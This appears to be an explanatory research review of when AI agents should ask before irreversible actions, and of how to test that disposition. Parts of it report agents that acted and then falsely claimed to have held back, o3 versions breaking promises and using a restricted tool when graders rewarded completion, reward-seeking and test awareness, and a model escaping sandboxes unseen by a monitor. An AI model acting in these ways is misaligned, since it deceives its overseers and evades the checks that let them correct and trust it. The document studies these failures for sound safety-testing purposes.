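| Claude-5-Sonnet | 468 of 2,160 (22%) | 83 of 2,160 (3.8%) |

These models rarely missed a necessary question but asked many needless ones. The rule already favours asking, since under it the assistant would ask about the folder even at 99.9% confidence if the folder might hold needed records. If a model asks when it should act even under this rule, the answer cannot improve its choice.

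This does not mean that the models of autumn 2026 ask too much in general. Each puzzle states what is unknown, and two of the four responses the model can choose from are questions (one about preferences, one about the group's objective), so the model hardly has to notice that information is missing. It also has no files to delete and no long task to finish. AgentAbstain tested older models, but in a setting much closer to real work, and found that they acted too often. ClarifyMT-Bench, a benchmark of longer conversations, likewise found that models tended to answer when they should have asked.

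The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In a separate set of 540 pairs of puzzles, GPT-6-Astra made the right decision on both puzzles in 77% of pairs. When Li and colleagues spelled out what a response had to contain, this rose to 98%. Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. Much of the needless asking therefore came from how the researchers posed the puzzles, and developers might be able to reduce it with clearer instructions.

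A model can also be right to ask but ask a useless question. GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response 93% of the time, but only 51% of its responses passed a check of their content. The low pass rate is partly due to the check itself. All 720 of the model's proposals to change the requirements failed because they left out a field that the instructions had not clearly requested.

A follow-up with clear instructions better tests whether the questions were useful. In each of 540 puzzles, GPT-6-Astra had to ask a question or request a change, receive a reply and then choose. It succeeded in 99.1% of cases, compared with 99.8% when it received the information without asking. Claude-5-Sonnet did less well, often because it chose before receiving the reply.

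### Asking too late

Even a well-chosen question can be useless if the agent has already done the work that depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose an upper limit on what an answer is worth at time *t*:

VoI(*t*) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*)),

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information and cannot be undone. If an answer was worth 8 at the start and half of the work now rests on a guess, it is worth at most 4. Permanently deleting the folder takes the value of asking about it to 0 in one step.

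To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at set points while the agent worked. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the goal, such as what to produce, or the input, such as which data to use. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of repairs to real programs.

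| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it after 70% of the task made no difference. In the program repairs, learning the goal after 90% of the task still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, possibly because an agent can rewrite code it got wrong. This contradicts the paper's summary, which describes any information that arrives after the midpoint as worse than none. The samples are small, with between 18 and 28 combinations of task and model in each column, so a difference of a few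 hundredths means little.

The researchers then let three models from late 2025 ask questions freely in 100 sessions each, on simulated office tasks that were all missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task, and Claude asked halfway through. Judging by the results on MCP-Atlas, that is too late for questions about the goal.

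GPT-5.2 asked nothing in 48 sessions where something was missing, so it is doubtful that it is an over-asker, as Gulati and colleagues call it. Asking more didn't bring it more success, as it completed 3% of its tasks compared with Claude's 11%, though the models differ in many other ways.

### Teaching an agent when to ask

An agent can't decide whether to ask from a single confidence score, because confidence may be low when the request is vague or when the next step is difficult, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the agent separately rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request before each step. The uncertainty rating runs from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one with critical details missing, and the agent has to ask if the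 rating is at least 0.5. The method changes only the prompt, so it works with models that developers can't retrain.

Matsnev tested it on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them with details removed, such as "put a mug somewhere". The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were needed) and recall (the share of needed questions that it asked):

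F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Across five models, the method achieved an average F1 of 0.68 on the household tasks, 73% higher than a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks it reached about 0.46.

These scores are less impressive than the improvement suggests. Because half of the tasks were missing details, an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The method barely beats that on the household tasks and falls well short of it on the shopping tasks. On the shopping tasks with GPT-5.1, only 27% of the method's questions were needed, and it asked about 11% of the requests that were missing details.

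The scores the models reported were also unreliable. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks cut GPT-5.1's recall from 48% to 4%. Its confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every benchmark. The extra instructions also seemed to distract the agents, since average task success fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two.

Training can teach a model to ask fewer and better questions. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to write questions and compared two rewards. The first is given when an answer makes the user's true goal more probable, and the second is based on another model's assessment of each question. Both raised one agent's success on retail tasks from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline tasks, which were not part of the training, success rose from 14.3% to 17.3% with the first reward but fell to 8% with the second. A question can apparently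 be rated highly without helping the agent.

The benefit of training depended on the agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the stronger agents in the test, the trained model raised average success from 33.3% to 39.7%. A larger untrained model raised it to 39.6%, so training barely improved success. But training reduced the number of questions per task from 2.7 to 0.7, which would matter to a person who had to answer them.

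However, the question-writing model runs only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. A question at that point can help the agent recover from a failed flight search, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a folder.

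## How can one test whether a trained system keeps the split?

To show that an assistant keeps the split, testers need to find a pattern across many situations, not just one case where it asks before deleting a folder. As the assistant becomes less sure of an action and a mistake becomes harder to undo, it should take fewer irreversible actions and ask more questions that could change its choice. This pattern should also appear with tools the assistant did not encounter in training, and it should persist after further training.

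Testers can compare the pattern with the threshold from the first section, 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the loss from asking and *L* is the loss from a wrong deletion. With *c* = 1, the assistant should switch from asking to deleting when its confidence that the deletion is right reaches 0.9 if *L* is 10, 0.99 if *L* is 100 and 0.999 if *L* is 1,000. Developers may want a more cautious assistant, so the exact switching points matter less than whether they rise as *L* grows.

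More doubt doesn't always call for more questions, since below a 10% chance of junk the assistant should simply leave the folder alone.

### Changing one thing at a time

In ordinary work, precious files often have alarming names, and deleting them is often permanent. A test that keeps these features together can't show which of them the assistant responds to. A better test varies each one independently:

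- The folder is junk with probability 0.8 or 0.999.
- A wrong deletion loses 100 because it is permanent, or 2 because the folder goes to the trash.
- Asking subtracts 1 because the owner is free, or 9 because the owner is giving a live presentation.
- The folder has a dull name or an alarming one, such as "CRITICAL".

This gives 16 situations. The assistant should have to work out the probability, for example from records showing that 800 or 999 of 1,000 similar folders were junk. It should also be able to see that a script chose the names at random. Otherwise an alarming name would be good evidence that the folder matters, and the assistant would be right to react to it.

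The table shows how four assistants would behave in four of these situations. The one that never asks either deletes or leaves things alone, whichever is better. The one that reacts to words asks when the name is alarming and deletes when it isn't.

| Situation | Keeps the split | Always asks | Never asks | Reacts to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 junk, permanent, owner free, dull name | Ask | Ask | Leave alone | Delete |
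| 0.8 junk, trash folder, owner free, alarming name | Delete | Ask | Delete | Ask |
| 0.999 junk, permanent, owner free, alarming name | Delete | Ask | Delete | Ask |
| 0.8 junk, permanent, owner busy, dull name | Leave alone | Ask | Leave alone | Delete |

Only the first situation separates the assistant that never asks from the one that keeps the split. The assistant that never asks makes the best choice in 14 of the 16 situations, so an average score of 88% would make it look excellent. Testers should therefore report each situation separately. They should also weight each error by the loss it causes. A needless question about the folder that goes to the trash loses 0.6, while deleting the first folder without asking loses 19.

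Scoring situations in pairs, as Liu and colleagues do, also helps, and requiring consistency across larger groups is stricter. Li and colleagues built their puzzles in groups of six. GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response to 93% of single puzzles, but to both puzzles in only 86% of pairs and to all six in 65% of groups.

Li and colleagues also built pairs to rule out shortcuts. In some puzzles about assigning objects to people, both versions gave each person the same number of permitted objects, and each object the same number of permitted people. Only one version had a complete solution, but an agent could not tell which was which by counting options. For the folder, testers could similarly match the length of the request, the number of files and the name of the delete command.

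### Checking that the answer matters

An assistant may have learned to ask a question and then ignore the answer. To detect this, testers can save the state of the run when the assistant asks about deleting a folder, then continue it twice. In one continuation the owner replies that the folder is junk, and in the other that it holds needed records. Testers then subtract the deletion rate after the second reply from the rate after the first.

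An assistant that deletes the folder 95% of the time when the owner replies "junk" and 1% of the time when the owner replies "needed" scores 94 points. One that deletes it 60% of the time after either reply scores 0, because the reply doesn't affect what it does. An assistant that leaves the folder alone after either reply is safe but wastes the owner's time, and it also scores 0.

Two further cases are worth testing. If the owner says "probably junk, but I haven't looked", the assistant has learned little and should not delete the folder permanently. If the owner doesn't reply, the assistant should keep waiting or do other work.

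Testers should use the assistant's actions to judge whether it keeps the split. Liu and colleagues sorted their tools by whether they look something up, verify something or change something. For tasks that involved a change, an agent passed only if the log of its tool calls matched a language model's reading of its final message. In 115 runs, agents acted and then claimed they had held back, and the combined check caught 98 of them. In the other 17, the task was only to provide information, so the log contained no forbidden action.

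Automatic scoring can also fail in the other direction. When Li and colleagues tested whether models could ask a question, receive an answer and then choose, their scoring program rejected 501 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 540 first responses because the model had wrapped them in code formatting. The model never got its answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it would have used them. People should read at least a sample of the failures.

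### How many trials are enough?

Roughly 30 to 40 trials in each of two situations are usually enough to detect the general pattern, such as an asking rate of 90% in one and 60% in the other. Showing that a disastrous deletion is rare takes far more trials.

Suppose the assistant fails with probability *f* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

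(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and more if any failures occur.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
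|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 63,000 |

Even 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough, since at 1,000 risky decisions a day it allows a disaster about every ten days.

Ordinary use produces these trials slowly. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of actions were irreversible, so collecting 30,000 irreversible actions would take about 3.75 million actions in total. Testers therefore have to construct risky situations, and the bound then applies to the mix of situations they constructed.

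The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 300 trials consist of 30 situations, each reworded ten times, and the assistant does the same thing in all ten versions of a situation. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 9.5%.

Flawed tasks also limit what these tests can measure. Liu and colleagues' program generates new tasks, which gives testers cases that no model has trained on. Three people separately judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. That is good for a benchmark, but if even 2% of tasks have the wrong answer marked as correct, testers can't measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 without checking each apparent failure by hand.

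### Further training can wear the split away

A bound applies to the version of the assistant that was tested. Developers usually keep training the assistant, and even unrelated training can change a disposition.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial learner whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If none of the available actions showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

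An assistant could stop asking questions in this way. Suppose it asks a question in 20% of its attempts at a new set of tasks. The simulated users in these tasks never reply, so attempts with a question succeed 60% of the time and the others 70%. If each round of training makes attempts more or less common in proportion to their success, the share with a question falls to about 18% after one round and 5% after ten, even though no developer decided to discourage questions. Once the assistant had stopped asking entirely, rewarding questions would have no effect, because there would be none to reward.

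Testers should therefore repeat the test after each stage of training, using situations that played no part in it.

### Learning the wrong lesson from good training

Even an assistant that passes every time may have learned something other than what its developers intended. The best-known example comes from a game in which a reinforcement learning agent runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it in 2022, the agent ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training.

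A 2018 program was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. An assistant could likewise learn to ask before running any command that contains the word "delete". It would pass any test that used such commands, but it would overwrite the same records without asking if the command were called "sync".

Being able to ask for help doesn't fully solve the problem. In the 2024 paper *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues gave the agent in the coin game a supervisor to consult. Asking improved its results, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask tended to request help only after it had made a mistake. The agent did not seem to represent the coin at all, so it did not detect anything unusual when the coin was in a new place. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, from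 2025, made this problem a benchmark in which an agent trains without an expert and must then decide, under changed conditions, when to hand over control.

The obvious remedy is to vary the training and the tests, for example by moving the coin or renaming the delete command. This works when testers can think of the feature the agent has wrongly learned to rely on.

### Pleasing the grader

Varied tests are much less useful against an assistant that has learned to work out what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the assistant's behaviour, usually an automatic process. If it rewards careful questions, the assistant asks them in every variation the testers invent.

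In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell a model that seeks reward from one that does what its developers want. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

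| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version behaved almost perfectly when it believed that honesty earned the reward, so it would have passed a test that visibly rewarded honesty. The models tested were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and the released model may behave differently.

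Højmark and colleagues taught these beliefs through training because stating them in the prompt can fail. In one example, GPT-5.5 sided with the user because it took a stated conflict between grader and user as a test. They also checked the method on models with known habits, and it correctly identified those trained to please a user, a grader or OpenAI's leadership. A model trained to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

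The same method could test the split. One copy of the assistant would learn that its grader rewards asking before irreversible actions while its developers want speed, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If the assistant asks mainly when it thinks the grader rewards asking, its caution depends on being graded. Running this test requires retraining the model, so in practice only its developer can do it unless the model is openly available.

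It isn't clear how common the problem is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be right.

Recent theory offers one explanation of when reward-seeking should appear. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

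If this is right, varying the training makes it harder for an assistant to rely on the word "delete", but it may also give the assistant more reason to study the grader. Developers should probably keep the variety and test separately for reward-seeking during training.

An assistant can also behave well because it suspects a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. This doesn't prove that considering the possibility changed the model's behaviour. But the statistical bound assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use, and more trials cannot check that assumption if the assistant recognises them all as tests.

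### Four kinds of assurance

Behavioural tests are only one reason to trust an assistant. Each alternative depends on different assumptions.

| Source of assurance | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about an algorithm | Every situation that meets the theorem's conditions, including untested ones | The conditions hold, and the program follows the algorithm |
| Separate rule that blocks irreversible acts | Every attempt the rule recognises, whatever the assistant's reasons | The rule recognises all such acts, and the assistant cannot bypass or change it |
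| Behavioural tests | The whole trained system, in situations like those tested | Real use resembles the tests, and the assistant doesn't behave differently when tested |
| Inspection of internal states | Differences in reasoning that behaviour may not reveal | The readings mean what researchers think, and the states affect behaviour |

Of the four, only a proof can cover infinitely many situations. But the guarantees for safe exploration and for deferring to a mentor apply to particular algorithms and don't show that a trained language model has the same disposition. Developers can more easily prove something about a small program that surrounds the model, such as the robots' safety check, which works no matter what their planner proposes.

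A rule that blocks irreversible acts is such a program. For example, it might refuse to permanently delete any folder until the owner has approved deleting that folder. It works equally well whether the assistant misgeneralised, seeks reward or recognises tests. However, it only enforces caution. The assistant may still ask useless questions or none, and a tired owner may approve whatever it proposes.

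The rule must also detect the act however it is performed. A rule that checked only the ordinary delete function would have missed the terminal command that removed the family photographs in the first section. Detection is harder when software has to judge whether an action is suspicious. The UK institute tested a monitor that had access only to models' actions as they tried to escape from simulated restricted environments. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without an alarm, 凤凰网 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards switched off and refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

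Inspection could in principle answer the question that behaviour leaves open, which is why the assistant asks for it. The easiest method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning can leave things out. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39% to 42%. Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK institute found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

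Researchers can instead examine the network's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the readings connected awareness of being tested to a particular choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether to trust the test results more or less.

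Researchers inspecting a system for the split would learn most by changing an internal state as well as reading it. If they find activity that seems to represent doubt about the owner's wishes, they can increase that activity artificially while leaving the folder and the request unchanged. An assistant that asks because of its doubt should then ask more often. If it doesn't, either the researchers have misread the activity or the assistant asks for some other reason.

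Combining these methods can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose the assistant attempts a wrong, irreversible deletion in at most 1% of decisions, and a blocking rule misses at most 1% of those attempts. If the two failures are independent, a disaster happens at most once in 10,000 decisions. Testers could support each 1% figure with 300 trials without a failure, whereas testing the combination directly would take 30,000.

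The failures are unlikely to be independent, though. An unfamiliar command such as "sync" can confuse the assistant and escape the rule for the same reason. If the rule misses half of the deletions that the assistant wrongly attempts, the combined failure rate is 1 in 200. Testers should therefore try the rule on the assistant's actual mistakes, few of which would appear in a list of typical delete commands.
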